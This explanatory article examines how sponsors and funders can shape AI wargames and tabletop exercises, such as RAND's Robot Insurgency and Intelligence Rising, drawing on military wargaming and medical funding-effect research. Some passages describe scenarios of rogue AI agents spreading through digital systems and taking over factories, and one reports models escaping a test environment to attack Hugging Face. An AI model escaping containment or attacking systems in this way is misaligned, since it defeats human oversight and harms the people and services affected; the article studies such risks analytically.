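# Sponsor influence on AI wargames and scenario exercises

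## What AI wargames and scenario exercises are, and who pays for them

AI wargames and scenario exercises are structured events in which people work through a possible future with advanced artificial intelligence, usually playing government officials or company executives. Research institutes, charities, governments and companies run them, and the results appear in policy papers and the press as reasons to act. An exercise's sponsor is the person or organisation that commissions it or pays for it. Often one organisation does both. When a foundation gives money to an institute and the institute decides what to play, the foundation is the funder and the institute is the commissioner. Sponsor influence is anything either of them does to shape the design, the play or the reported findings. Even an exercise heavily influenced by its sponsor can reach a correct conclusion.

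AI wargames take their form from military wargames. The American armed forces have used wargames since the late nineteenth century to support plans, weigh purchases and train officers, and their own specialists have written frankly about misuse. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004), a study by the research organisation CNA for the US Naval War College, describes how professional games fail. Much of this also applies to AI wargames, where designers have far less experience to check a game against.

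### Wargames, tabletop exercises and scenarios

A wargame is an exercise in which human players make decisions in a conflict or crisis and face the consequences. Deciding those consequences is called adjudication, and it can rest on fixed rules, dice, models or an umpire's judgement. The red team plays the adversary. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the wargaming initiative at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, has published a definition with two colleagues that lists four elements: human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario. When Schneider began collecting old games for an archive, many did not fit this definition. Reports on the Pentagon's political-military games of the 1960s carried a preface saying that these were not wargames in the typical sense.

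A tabletop exercise is a discussion, usually a few hours long, in which players respond in role to an unfolding scenario. "Scenario exercise" is the broadest term and covers any structured attempt to describe or explore several possible futures, with or without role play. Planners use scenarios to prepare for futures that are plausible but not likely. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to Herman Kahn's work at the research organisation RAND in the 1960s, and its popularity in business to Shell's use of it during the 1973 oil crisis.

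Organisers use these labels loosely, so it is safer to look at what the players do than at what the invitation says.

### One exercise from commission to report

RAND, a nonprofit American research organisation, runs a series of exercises called Day After AGI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, but Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) note in *Infinite Potential* that some people reserve the term for a system that can rapidly reach superhuman ability. A player who expects an AI like a tireless office worker will advise the president differently from one who expects a superhuman strategist.

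RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI developed a scenario called Robot Insurgency on its own initiative, without an outside client, and funded it from RAND's own income and philanthropic gifts. The team wanted to know how the US government should prepare for large cyberattacks that AI agents assist or carry out. It emphasized the loss of human control over AI because people often describe that risk as very large. The team designed the scenario to have two turns, fit into two hours and need no preparation, so that many different groups could play it.

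The team first invited current and former officials whose offices dealt with AI policy, then agencies with national security duties, and then people recommended by invitees and RAND's own experts. Analysts from RAND, universities and other think tanks filled the remaining seats. The team held four runs of the exercise over two months from spring 2025, each with one group of 11 to 14 players. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials and 33 were analysts.

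The players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the group of senior officials that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator leads the exercise, playing the National Security Advisor. Before making any decisions, the players receive the scenario's framing, meaning its assumptions, wording, time frame and options. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months ahead, with politics and technology much as they are today. An expert then briefs the players on turn one. A cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks are under way around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players argue about whom to blame and what to recommend. In turn two, set a week later, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, are spreading through the world's digital systems and have begun to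 take over factories. The players make new recommendations and review their earlier ones.

Notetakers record the discussion. RAND analysts compare the notes from all four runs and write the after-action report, which describes the exercise and its findings. The main finding of this exercise was that players needed to know quickly who was behind the attack, because a response aimed at China would rule out the cooperation with China that they would need against a rogue AI. Players also wanted a way to analyse AI systems quickly, sturdier infrastructure and a plan made in advance.

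Turn two follows regardless of what the players recommended in turn one. Nobody adjudicates their advice, and there is no red team. By Schneider's list, the lack of consequences makes this a tabletop exercise, not a wargame, although RAND uses "game" and "exercise" interchangeably. In an essay that Weuve and colleagues reprint, Robert Rubel of the Naval War College proposed checking whether the analysis deals with what happened in the game or only with what participants said. Robot Insurgency provides evidence of what participants said. It shows that experienced people, given this crisis, asked for better attribution, but it could not test whether better attribution would have got them out of the crisis.

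The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario forecast *AI 2027*, runs an exercise of about four hours in which 8 to 14 players take roles such as the US president, China and the head of the leading AI company. In Intelligence Rising, a game started by researchers in Oxford and Cambridge, teams representing states and technology firms commit to actions each turn, and a facilitator decides what happens as a result. Its designers call it a tabletop exercise, but it has rules and consequences and would pass Schneider's test for a wargame. RAND's series has also grown. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants about a virus created with the help of AI.

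### What an exercise can be for

People run exercises to explore a problem, test a plan, teach or persuade. The legal and security publication Lawfare lists only teaching, exploration and analysis. Persuasion is harder to admit to, though defence specialists do not condemn it outright. Weuve and colleagues consider winning support for a doctrine a workable objective if the audience respects gaming and has not already made up its mind. Rubel accepts games that demonstrate a concept if the organisers run them fairly.

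Most AI exercises serve several purposes at once. In a 2025 appeal for donations, the AI Futures Project cited its tabletop exercises as an example of how it informs the world about its forecasts and recommendations. It also planned sessions for senior officials in Washington and mentioned two people who said that playing had led them to change career path. A career change is a good result for a game meant to teach or persuade, but it isn't evidence of whether the forecast is right. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* lists the aims of its series as anticipating risks, testing strategies and informing policy. A two-hour discussion can help anticipate risks and inform policy, but it can test a strategy only weakly because the only check is the players' own second thoughts.

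Elizabeth Bartels, who co-directs RAND's Center for Gaming, sorted the games that inform policy into four types, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise. System exploration games draw out experts' mental models of a problem and how it may develop. Robot Insurgency is mainly of this type. Alternative conditions games vary the circumstances in which players decide, to see whether their decisions change. Schneider's group used a similar approach to study how different network structures for early warning affect the stability between rival powers, with more than 200 players over two years. Innovation games are used to find options outside current practice, such as a new way for two rival states to check that neither is secretly training a larger AI system. Evaluation games are used to judge players' actions against a standard, as when an agency wants to see whether its staff would follow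 its emergency plan.

These types support different claims. System exploration can reveal what a set of experts believes, but its results depend heavily on who those experts are. To show that some condition changes behaviour, an organiser has to vary the condition. *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, a War on the Rocks article advising sponsors, says that broad questions tend to generate areas for further analysis, while focused ones generate specific hypotheses. Neither is a tested result, so a sponsor who wants one has to pay for more work after the game.

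### Why a teaching game is weak evidence for a forecast

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe Intelligence Rising as "primarily designed for pedagogical purposes", and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Intelligence Rising* page presents it as a training workshop. Yet Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) said that six years of these simulations validated growing alarm about runaway competition and the reckless adoption of unsafe technology.

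A teacher picks events more for what students will learn from them than for how often they happen in real life. The designers of Intelligence Rising arranged the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early. They then observed that companies outpaced governments in most games, which is partly a result of that design. They also sped up technical progress, partly so that the geopolitical background would stay familiar to players. That is sensible for a workshop, but it means the pace of events in the game is not evidence of the pace outside it.

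The remaining finding depends on the scenario's premises. If firms move this fast and governments start this late, people playing governments struggle to catch up. The game does not show how likely those premises are. The finding is worth knowing and may well describe the real world, but the evidence for that would have to come from outside the game. Weuve and colleagues list the phrase "game validated the concept" among the failures of analysis, arguing that games by their nature provide "issues raised", not lessons learned.

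The designers argue that the game is useful for exploring plausible futures, even though its main aim is to teach, because players may attempt almost anything. They also say that the path of AI progress they drew up in 2020 was a surprisingly reasonable approximation of what happened up to 2024. If so, that is some evidence of good forecasting, but they learned it by comparing their assumptions with events, and the 43 games they facilitated added nothing to that comparison.

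Some games have anticipated events. In the Sigma games of 1964, senior members of the Johnson administration played out escalation in Vietnam, and the games pointed to a long and expensive war in which gradual pressure would achieve little. In the Hoover Institution interview, Schneider calls it a puzzle that the same officials later advocated the policies that had failed in the games. Much of the foresight came from the control team, which judged how well bombing would work and how the public would react. One famous success, picked out afterwards, does not show how many other games were wrong. Girven describes the goal of RAND's Day After AGI series as "not prediction but preparedness".

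### The parts of a game, and where a sponsor can act

Weuve and colleagues divide a wargame into ten parts and treat each as a place where the game can fail. They chose not to list the sponsor as a participant because they thought the problems sponsors cause belong under objectives and audience. However, a sponsor who wants to can influence all ten parts.

| Part | What it covers | Where a sponsor can act |
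|---|---|---|
| Objectives | The purpose of the game and the questions it should address | Choosing the question; keeping an unstated aim beside the stated one |
| Scenario | The opening situation, the players' goals and their options | Asking for a particular threat, date or adversary; leaving options out |
| Database | Facts and figures on capabilities and surroundings | Supplying its own estimates, for instance of what an AI system can do |
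| Models | Tables or formulas that stand in for parts of reality | Requiring a model that it owns or prefers |
| Rules and procedures | The order of play and the method of adjudication | Approving rules that make some actions costly or impossible |
| Infrastructure | Rooms, software, networks and supplies | Setting a budget that limits how closely the setting resembles the real one |
| Participants | Players, observers, and the controllers who run the game | Nominating players; sending its own staff to watch |
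| Analysis | The account of what players decided and why | Pressing for a quick summary; rejecting inconvenient conclusions |
| Culture and environment | The habits and loyalties of the institutions involved | Making some views awkward for its employees to voice |
| Audience | Everyone outside the game with an interest in it | Deciding who reads the report |

The database and models deserve more suspicion in an AI exercise than in a naval one, because players have little experience they can use to challenge them. Officers who fly an aircraft can object when a model gets it wrong, but nobody has operated an AGI, so the figures for it come from forecasts.

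In the CNA study, Weuve and colleagues call a game healthy if it meets its objectives, provided that a game is able to meet them. If a sponsor commissions a game to win support for a programme and the game does so, it is healthy in this sense, even if its findings are false. Weuve and colleagues warn that a healthy game can have noxious side effects.

### Who pays

Three programmes account for much of the published record on AI wargames and scenario exercises, and all three disclose their funding sources. Government and military wargaming is older and larger, but less of it is public.

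| Exercise | Who commissions it | Who pays | Date of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day After AGI | RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI | RAND's operating income and philanthropic gifts. Donors named for Robot Insurgency: DALHAP Investments, Ergo Impact, Founders Pledge, Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse, Good Ventures, Jaan Tallinn, Longview, Open Philanthropy | July 2026; donor names from 2025 |
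| AI Futures Project exercise | The AI Futures Project | The Survival and Flourishing Fund, one major individual donor, smaller gifts and grants | Undated statement on its website |
| Intelligence Rising | Its designers, now through the charity Technology Strategy Roleplay; clients book workshops | For the research, the Long-Term Future Fund and later a donation from Ramana Kumar; for many workshops, the clients | February 2025 |
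| Government and military games | Departments and commands, such as the US Navy or Strategic Command | Public budgets | Varies by game |

For the RAND series, the current statement on RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page again lists operating income and gifts as the funding sources, and adds that donors and grantors have no influence over findings or recommendations. RAND also publishes a list of supporters for the centre's whole division. The list includes Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Audacious Project and Fathom, but does not tie any donor to the exercises. On operating income, RAND's *How We're Funded* says that outside bodies, including US federal agencies and allied governments, sponsor most of its research, and that philanthropy pays for questions too big, complex or new for those clients.

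A grant from the same period illustrates how little a funder can be involved in commissioning an exercise. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records a $2.5 million gift made in May 2025, recommended by the head of Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend it at his discretion, and he divided it among a training programme, a graduate school, a centre for the study of China and a research fund. A donor who gives on those terms chooses the institution, knowing roughly what interests the people there, but does not choose the scenario.

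The AI Futures Project makes the forecasts, designs and runs the exercise, and raises the money. In September 2025 it announced $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic grantmaker, and $3.05 million from private donors.

Intelligence Rising is the only one of the three that sells a substantial number of sessions. Of the 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues analysed, 22 were paid workshops. Four of the 43 were for AI companies and two were for insurance companies; much of the rest were for think tanks, universities and student groups. Facilitators earned a fixed rate for paid games and often waived it. The Charity Commission's entry for *Technology Strategy Roleplay* shows an income of £306,497 for the year to 5 April 2025.

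Military sponsors tend to be customers in a more direct sense. Schneider told the Hoover Institution that the Naval War College now mostly runs games for large organisations that each want something from the game, and that its staff write the report "for the sponsor's eyes". Remarks that would embarrass the sponsor are unlikely to appear in the report, and the public record rarely includes the raw notes.

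Who funded an exercise is a reason to examine it closely, but it does not establish a funding effect, which is a measured tendency of studies to favour their funders' interests. Measuring this effect requires many studies of similar questions paid for by different funders. Few AI exercises have been published, and philanthropists with a declared concern about AI risk pay for a good share of them, so there are few exercises with other funders to compare them with.

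### Choosing the question and choosing the answer

Sponsors are supposed to give direction. According to Weuve and colleagues, the sponsor, designer and analyst agree on the problem before design work starts, and the designer has to press for clarity because a sponsor's first ideas are often vague. War on the Rocks compares good guidance to a commander's intent because it states what the game must achieve and lets the designers decide how. A sponsor can therefore properly choose to pay for a game about rogue AI agents rather than one about unemployment.

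Interference begins when the sponsor decides the answer. Rubel describes how this happens in defence. The sponsor has the planning and evaluation done in advance, under controlled conditions. The "game" is then a discussion of those results among participants and moderators picked by the sponsor, and the report states what the game "demonstrated". Rubel doubted that anyone could fix this while large procurement budgets, organisational power and careers were at stake, and suggested an inspector general for wargames.

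One of the failures in the CNA list is the pre-ordained outcome, where a player who plays to win breaks the game. A practical test for it is whether capable players, acting within the rules, could have produced a result that the sponsor would have disliked. If they could not, the game is no evidence for its conclusion. The conclusion may still be true, but assessing it means examining whatever persuaded the sponsor before the game.

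The main finding of Robot Insurgency was that players put attribution first, and nothing in the published design forced them to. Its other findings are harder to judge. The RAND team set out to learn which capabilities and plans players wished they had, and the report lists capabilities and plans. Nobody dictated the items on that list, but the question left little room for players to say that the government already had what it needed or should leave the problem to others.

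## How the sponsor shapes the question

Before anyone writes a scenario or invites a player, the sponsor agrees the purpose of the game with its director, who is responsible for designing and delivering it. A bias introduced at this point carries into the scenario, the players and the rules. In *The Three Witches of War Gaming* (2014), Stephen Downes-Martin, then a research professor at the US Naval War College, draws on more than thirty years in the field to describe how senior people interfere with games. His three witches are the director's superiors, the senior players who lead each team, and the sponsor together with the sponsor's chain of command.

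Downes-Martin gives two reasons for keeping all of them away from the design. They usually lack the skill, even if they once designed games themselves. He cites research suggesting that specialists who spend years in leadership rarely do their old job as well afterwards, and that past success makes senior people overconfident about events they cannot control. They also have a conflict of interest. If someone who wants a particular answer adjusts the method that produces it, readers have good reason to doubt the result.

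Downes-Martin borrows three risk factors that the physicist David Goodstein found in nearly all cases of scientific fraud. Those responsible thought they already knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in a field where nobody expects to reproduce an individual experiment exactly. Downes-Martin warns that all three may apply to the stakeholders of any wargame on an important security problem. They could also apply to AI exercises, because organisers often have published views on where AI is heading, their funding may depend on the subject seeming urgent, and no two groups of players will have the same discussion. However, Goodstein's pattern comes from known frauds, and many honest researchers also expect a particular answer and face career pressure. The factors can therefore help reviewers decide where to check, but can't be used to estimate how often they would find a problem.

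Defence has few routine checks of this kind. The advocacy group ARI complains that the Pentagon does not analyse the overall impact of its wargaming or require standard reports of insights, costs and outcomes.

### What Downes-Martin saw

Midway through a major wargame, Downes-Martin watched a senior leader from the director's chain of command and the sponsor's action officer (the staff member handling the game for the sponsor) override the director's objections and change the design. The game lost information that the sponsor needed, and analysts could no longer relate events before the change to those after it. In another game, a retired three-star officer leading a team redesigned the game during play, and the director lacked the skill and courage to stop him. This harmed the results delivered to the game's sponsor, a serving four-star officer.

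A third case arose before any design work began. A sponsor's staff told Downes-Martin what the sponsor's top objective was and saw no need for him to meet the sponsor. He refused to continue until they met. When they did, the sponsor flatly contradicted the staff.

In all three cases, interference made the game less useful to the sponsor, or would have done, and in none did it produce a more flattering answer. The cases are therefore better evidence that interference damages quality than that sponsors get the conclusions they want. On the second claim, Downes-Martin offers only the general remark that sponsors "all too often" arrive with a poor solution or a preconceived answer. He relies on experience rather than measurement and does not say how many games he watched without trouble, so readers cannot tell from his article how common interference is.

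A more recent study, *Sociocultural Dynamics of the Defense Wargaming Community of Practice* (Gawrys, 2026), used ethnography to examine how institutional traditions and norms shape the way defence professionals run games. It was part of a larger project at START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland. According to START's *Wargaming, Social Complexity, and Asymmetric Threats*, the project found that wargamers value accuracy, creativity and improvement, and work in a competitive, high-stakes setting that US defence culture has deeply shaped. This setting influences their opinions, decisions and practices.

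That fits Downes-Martin's point about career pressure, since people who compete for work have a reason to keep clients happy. But the support is indirect, because the summary findings describe the setting rather than sponsors' conduct and include no figure for how often sponsors interfere. The Pentagon, the largest customer for American defence wargames, sponsored this study of wargame makers through its Basic Research Office.

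### The interview on objectives

Downes-Martin's remedy is an interview of about an hour between the director and the sponsor, with the action officer in the room. The director asks four questions in this order:

1. "What do you want?" The sponsor has usually answered this already in the first request, and the director does not argue.
2. "Why do you want it?" The director keeps asking why each answer matters until the priorities are clear. This is also when the director finds out who will receive the results, who has a stake in them and when the sponsor needs them.
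3. "Why don't you have it?" The reasons nobody has solved the problem tend to bring out hidden agendas, institutional pressures and earlier failures.
4. "When are you rotating out of here?" Officers change posts often, and a report that arrives after its sponsor has left may have no effect.

The director then writes a paper of one to three pages for the sponsor to correct or sign. In a game about sea bases, which are groups of ships that do the work of a land base, the sponsor said it was important that a sea base was easier to protect. Asked why, he said it was easier to disperse than a land base. Asked why that mattered, he said he wanted as much flexibility as possible in sending forces. Downes-Martin turns such answers into a diagram. The nouns show which actors the game must represent, the verbs show what they must be able to do, and the adjectives describe both. The director may finally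 conclude that the sponsor needs something other than a game.

Other organisations start in a similar way. CNA opens every project by asking what the sponsor wants wargaming to help it do and what objective the players should pursue, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. The Air Force Wargaming Institute's *The Structure of Wargaming* makes the sponsor conversation the first stage of a game. It requires that everyone document the work that follows and that findings come from data the game generated.

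The interview is better at stopping other people from hijacking the sponsor's objectives than at correcting the objectives themselves. Several entries in the sea-base diagram are claims in favour of sea bases, for example that they speed the flow of forces ashore, so a designer who follows the diagram faithfully could build the sponsor's beliefs into the game. Downes-Martin relies on the third question to expose such beliefs and on the director having the courage to act once they are exposed. The working-group report *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (2017) advises directors to keep the design and play as consistent as possible with the sponsor's preconceptions, so that the sponsor will accept the results, without letting those preconceptions drive the objectives, design or analysis. A director would probably struggle to do both reliably.

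Some AI exercises, such as Robot Insurgency and the AI Futures Project's game, have no outside sponsor to interview. Someone inside the organisation would have to ask colleagues why they want the game and who they hope to influence, and be free to write down an awkward answer.

### A preconceived answer

Sponsors can shape a finding in three ways, and the most obvious is to decide on it beforehand. Elizabeth Bartels, in her War on the Rocks advice to sponsors, explains why designers might go along with this. Many are contractors who want to please current and future clients. Others work in offices that develop military concepts and may feel pressure to support a "party line". She thinks the best defence is for designers to document their reasoning so that others can check it. She also advises against holding a game once stakeholders are reasonably sure of their approach, because its ideas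 will come too late to change the decision.

A navy that has spent ten years studying sea bases may well be right about them. But if it designs a game so that the result matches its view, readers may count the game as further evidence when the only evidence is the earlier study.

### A question that is too narrow

A sponsor can also leave the answer open but frame the question to exclude answers it would not welcome. In April 2026 the US Army brought 14 senior cybersecurity executives from companies including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike to the Pentagon for a half-day tabletop exercise. Officials described the effort as "designed to accelerate adoption of agentic AI for cyber defense" in the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). Agentic AI systems carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Each executive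 suggested how to handle a hypothetical conflict, and officers and officials then asked questions. Breaking Defense reported that an independent organisation designed and ran the exercise, and that it produced no definitive answers.

The half-day exercise was reasonable for an army that had already decided to adopt the technology. It could not help anyone decide whether to adopt it, because its purpose assumed adoption and some players came from companies that sell AI products. An independent designer offers little protection when the sponsor's question already assumes adoption.

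The same problem can arise in a more formal comparison. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a study by Jensen and Strohmeyer for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares three ways of organising a military staff around AI agents. They used three workshops of experienced officers and language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, according to the text reprinted by The Republic of Agora (2025). They tested each staff against a Chinese blockade, a firepower strike and a landing, and the one they call Adaptive did best in all three scenarios.

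All three staffs in the comparison relied on AI agents, so the scores can rank AI-enabled staffs but cannot show that an AI-enabled staff beats a conventional one. Jensen and Strohmeyer nevertheless conclude that smaller, faster staffs produce better options more quickly than larger traditional ones. They may be right, and they warn about weak networks and poor AI literacy among officers. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the use of AI across the department, paid for the study.

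### Choosing people who already agree

A sponsor can also shape the question without interfering in any team's work, by choosing which teams to fund. Suppose twenty research teams want to run exercises on AI. Ten think the main danger is losing control of AI systems, and ten think it is mass unemployment. A funder who worries about loss of control pays for the first ten and never contacts them again. Every team works honestly, and ten reports appear about loss of control and none about unemployment. Anyone who judged the two dangers by counting reports would be badly misled.

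Funders do choose people, and they say so. Open Philanthropy wrote in *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research 2024* (2024), its record of an earlier gift to RAND, that it had been impressed with the past work of RAND's president, Matheny, in government and at a technology think tank. It classed the gift as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI. Any careful donor would look at a person's record. But a funder who cares about a risk will tend to be impressed by people who take that risk seriously, so it is hard to tell from outside whether it chose them for their record or for their conclusions.

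Selection also explains why a disclosure statement like RAND's can be true but incomplete. Donors who picked a team whose views they shared would not need to influence its findings.

### The dispute over philanthropic money

Critics have made this complaint about RAND and about AI policy more widely. In December 2023, DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order*, which drew on reporting by Politico, described RAND's role in the order and its significant funding from Open Philanthropy. In the news report *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, AI and biosecurity researchers said that effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good, put undue emphasis on catastrophic risks that are largely unsupported by evidence. The report described Matheny as a member of the movement. The researchers also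 said that the movement's ties to leading AI firms suggested an effort to hold back competitors or distract regulators from harms that AI was already causing. Reporters also found that Open Philanthropy had paid the salaries of fellows who worked in federal departments, congressional committees and other think tanks.

RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that RAND exists to research critical current topics and share what it learns. Open Philanthropy has said that most of its funding in this area goes to developing talent and producing basic knowledge, and less to work that advocates specific measures.

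These replies address concerns about lobbying and interference better than concerns about selection. Paying to train people is one of the most effective ways to choose who works in a field and shape what they consider important. The critics' suspicion about motives is also weak, since ties to AI firms do not show that anyone changed a finding to suit those firms.

Knowing who funded an exercise cannot settle whether catastrophic risks deserve so much attention. The evidence has grown since the critics spoke. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* recounts that by August 2026 OpenAI's cybersecurity models had escaped from a testing environment, connected to the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a library of AI models and data. That incident was not a catastrophe, but it makes exercises about uncontrolled AI agents easier to defend, whoever pays for them.

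### The funding effect in medicine

Medical researchers have measured how sponsorship affects research. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the evidence organisation Cochrane, combined 75 studies that compared industry-sponsored research on drugs and medical devices with research that had other funding. The studies covered more than 8,000 trials.

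The results are given as risk ratios. A risk ratio is the share of industry-sponsored studies with a given feature divided by the share of other studies with it, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. The ratio was 1.27 for results showing that the product works, so if 60 of every 100 studies with other funding favoured the product, about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies would. It was 1.34 for overall conclusions in the product's favour. Conclusions also matched results less often in sponsored studies, with a ratio of 0.83, but this figure is less certain because it comes from six papers and the plausible range runs from 0.70 to 0.98.

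Lundh and colleagues could not explain the bias towards sponsors with the standard checks for flaws in a trial. A sponsored trial can use proper randomisation and still favour the sponsor, for example because of the question it was designed to answer. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists possible sources of this bias, from the framing of questions to "spin" in the conclusions.

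The later study *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92% of trials funded entirely by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those funded partly by industry. Trials that made their full protocol available were no less likely to favour the sponsor than the others. Openness may help readers spot a slanted question, but the study found no sign that it stops sponsors from asking one.

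Sponsorship does not always push results in the same direction. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled animal studies of cholesterol-lowering drugs. Conclusions favoured the drug in 18 of 19 studies with some industry sponsorship and in 21 of 28 without it, yet the measured effects were larger in the studies without industry money. One possible reason is that a company loses heavily if it takes a weak drug into human trials, so it has an interest in accurate results early on. A military sponsor who may have to fight according to a plan has a similar interest in finding out if the plan is bad, unlike a sponsor who only needs it approved.

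The size of the medical effect does not carry over to wargames. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that researchers could measure it because most trials declare their funding and many test similar treatments in similar ways. AI exercises do not yet allow such a comparison. A drug company also sells the product being tested, whereas a charity that funds an exercise on AI risk usually has nothing to sell. The closest parallel to the drug company is a technology company that reports on the value of its own technology.

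Two lessons do carry over. A competently run exercise can still favour its sponsor, so a lack of visible errors does not rule out bias. A report's conclusions can also depart from its results, so it is worth comparing its recommendations with what the players did. Neither lesson can show that a particular finding is wrong. Even at a ratio of 1.34, many of the sponsored studies that favoured a product would have done so with other funding.

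### European officials and independent evaluation

Some findings match an organiser's own work so closely that readers will wonder whether the work shaped the finding. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, July 2026) reports on three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing AI models. Among other things, the officials wanted independent technical capacity to evaluate AI risks, which is the kind of work the UK institute does. The exercises also drew on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which endorses no particular policy but whose chair, Bengio (2026), is affiliated with Mila.

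In each exercise, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The government had given the model's developer money and public backing, but it had no trustworthy way to assess the model independently and had to rely on what the developer chose to disclose. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable open-weight model, which had few safety constraints and which anyone could download and run.

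In the scenario, the government lost its ability to evaluate the model, and officials then had to say what it needed. Nothing in the published summary suggests that the organisers pressed anyone for an answer, and officials also suggested other measures, such as using public funding and procurement as leverage to get more information from developers. But the scenario made independent evaluation an obvious answer, and a correct one in that situation, so the exercise is only weak evidence that evaluation matters more than other measures.

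The finding may well be correct anyway. CEPA's *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion* argues that Europe has legal authority over AI but lacks an equivalent of the British institute and trusted arrangements for evaluating sensitive models. Anyone can check this claim about real institutions without playing a game. Germany has since moved to fill the gap by launching an AI security institute on 8 June 2026, as Grimm notes in *Getting frontier access*. The launch came about three weeks before the RAND report appeared.

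It is less clear that every country should build its own evaluation body. CEPA warns in its article on British standards that companies could face overlapping evaluation regimes if every government develops a competing one. The exercises could not settle this, because each put one country's officials in a crisis where their government had no evaluators. A shared European body, or an agreement to use the British one, might have served them just as well.

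### Animal advocates in the race to AGI

Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* reports on an exercise in Warsaw in September 2025. Sentient Futures, which works to steer the future towards the welfare of all sentient beings, brought together 19 leaders of the animal movement to test whether their strategies would still work if AI progressed rapidly. It adapted the game from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* exercise. It had already run the original once unchanged, then tried an animal welfare version at another event. The AI Futures Project gave early guidance, and the advocacy group Anima International paid for hosting.

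Players played governments, AI companies, meat producers, advocates, funders and the media in four rounds over three hours. The scenario began in January 2029, with China promoting an AI-managed system for raising caged chickens at home and in parts of Africa. After the second round, the organisers announced that American companies had built AGI. Mass campaigns against the Chinese system had little effect on consumers, who cared more about price and availability. As the risk of war grew, governments put food security ahead of animal welfare. Sentient Futures concluded that conventional campaigning had no time to work, and that the movement should prepare for AI and build relationships with AI companies.

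That conclusion suits Sentient Futures, the organiser, whose purpose is to make animal advocates think about AI. The players, who watched their usual methods fail, found it uncomfortable, and one said the game had made them sad. Their discomfort is some evidence that they weren't simply telling one another what they wanted to hear. It is much weaker evidence against the organiser's influence, since the failure of old methods would make Sentient Futures' work look necessary.

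The design accounts for part of the result. Sentient Futures observed that every run ended with the United States and China moving towards war. Those runs used the original *AI 2027* exercise or games adapted from it, so the similar endings may reflect the shared design more than anything about the world. The timetable was also too short for slow methods to work. Sentient Futures wrote that in a rerun it would make players spend more of their actions on animals and fewer on the AI race. It also described the opening forecast as amateur and said that the outcomes were not predictions.

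Single decisions also mattered a great deal. In the first round, the two players representing the United States issued an executive order banning cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells. The ban held back alternatives to meat there for the rest of the game. A different pair might have given the movement an opportunity.

The broader claim, that people and governments care less about animal welfare when food is short and war is likely, is plausible. Historians could test it by studying what happened to animal welfare rules during past wars and price shocks, which would be better evidence than another run of the same game. Sentient Futures instead points to events that resembled those in the game, including the assassination of the political activist Charlie Kirk the day after a game in which a donor tried to assassinate the US president. A single coincidence is very weak evidence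 that the game modelled food policy well.

### Scale AI and the case for AI in wargames

*Agentic Warfare* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026) is a policy brief about wargaming, presented on Scale AI's website in June 2026 as one of four briefs for the Pentagon. Because it is not an exercise, its conclusions come directly from the company, without players or a scenario. Scale AI argues that AI agents are mature enough for wide but bounded use in wargames. It calls for an "aggressive, force-wide surge in experimentation", as well as shared computing, approved models and several years of funding for them. The company supplies Donovan, an AI system that the Army War College has used in its games, and would have an obvious interest in such a programme.

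Yet the brief's first recommendation could hurt the company. Scale AI wants every major wargame that uses AI to compare staffs who have AI tools with staffs who do not. The CSIS study lacked this comparison. Although some of the brief's wording favours a positive result, such as the request for proof of "which tools improve" planning, a fair trial could still show that the tools are useless or harmful, provided that the company did not choose the tasks or the measures.

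The brief is less convincing on timing. Scale AI concedes that there is too little comparative evidence to guide adoption across the armed forces, but still describes the tools as mature enough to adopt at scale. If the trials are needed to find out what works, the surge should wait for their first results. Scale AI argues that the United States must learn quickly because China is already using AI in its own wargames. That is a reason to start the trials quickly, but not to assume their results.

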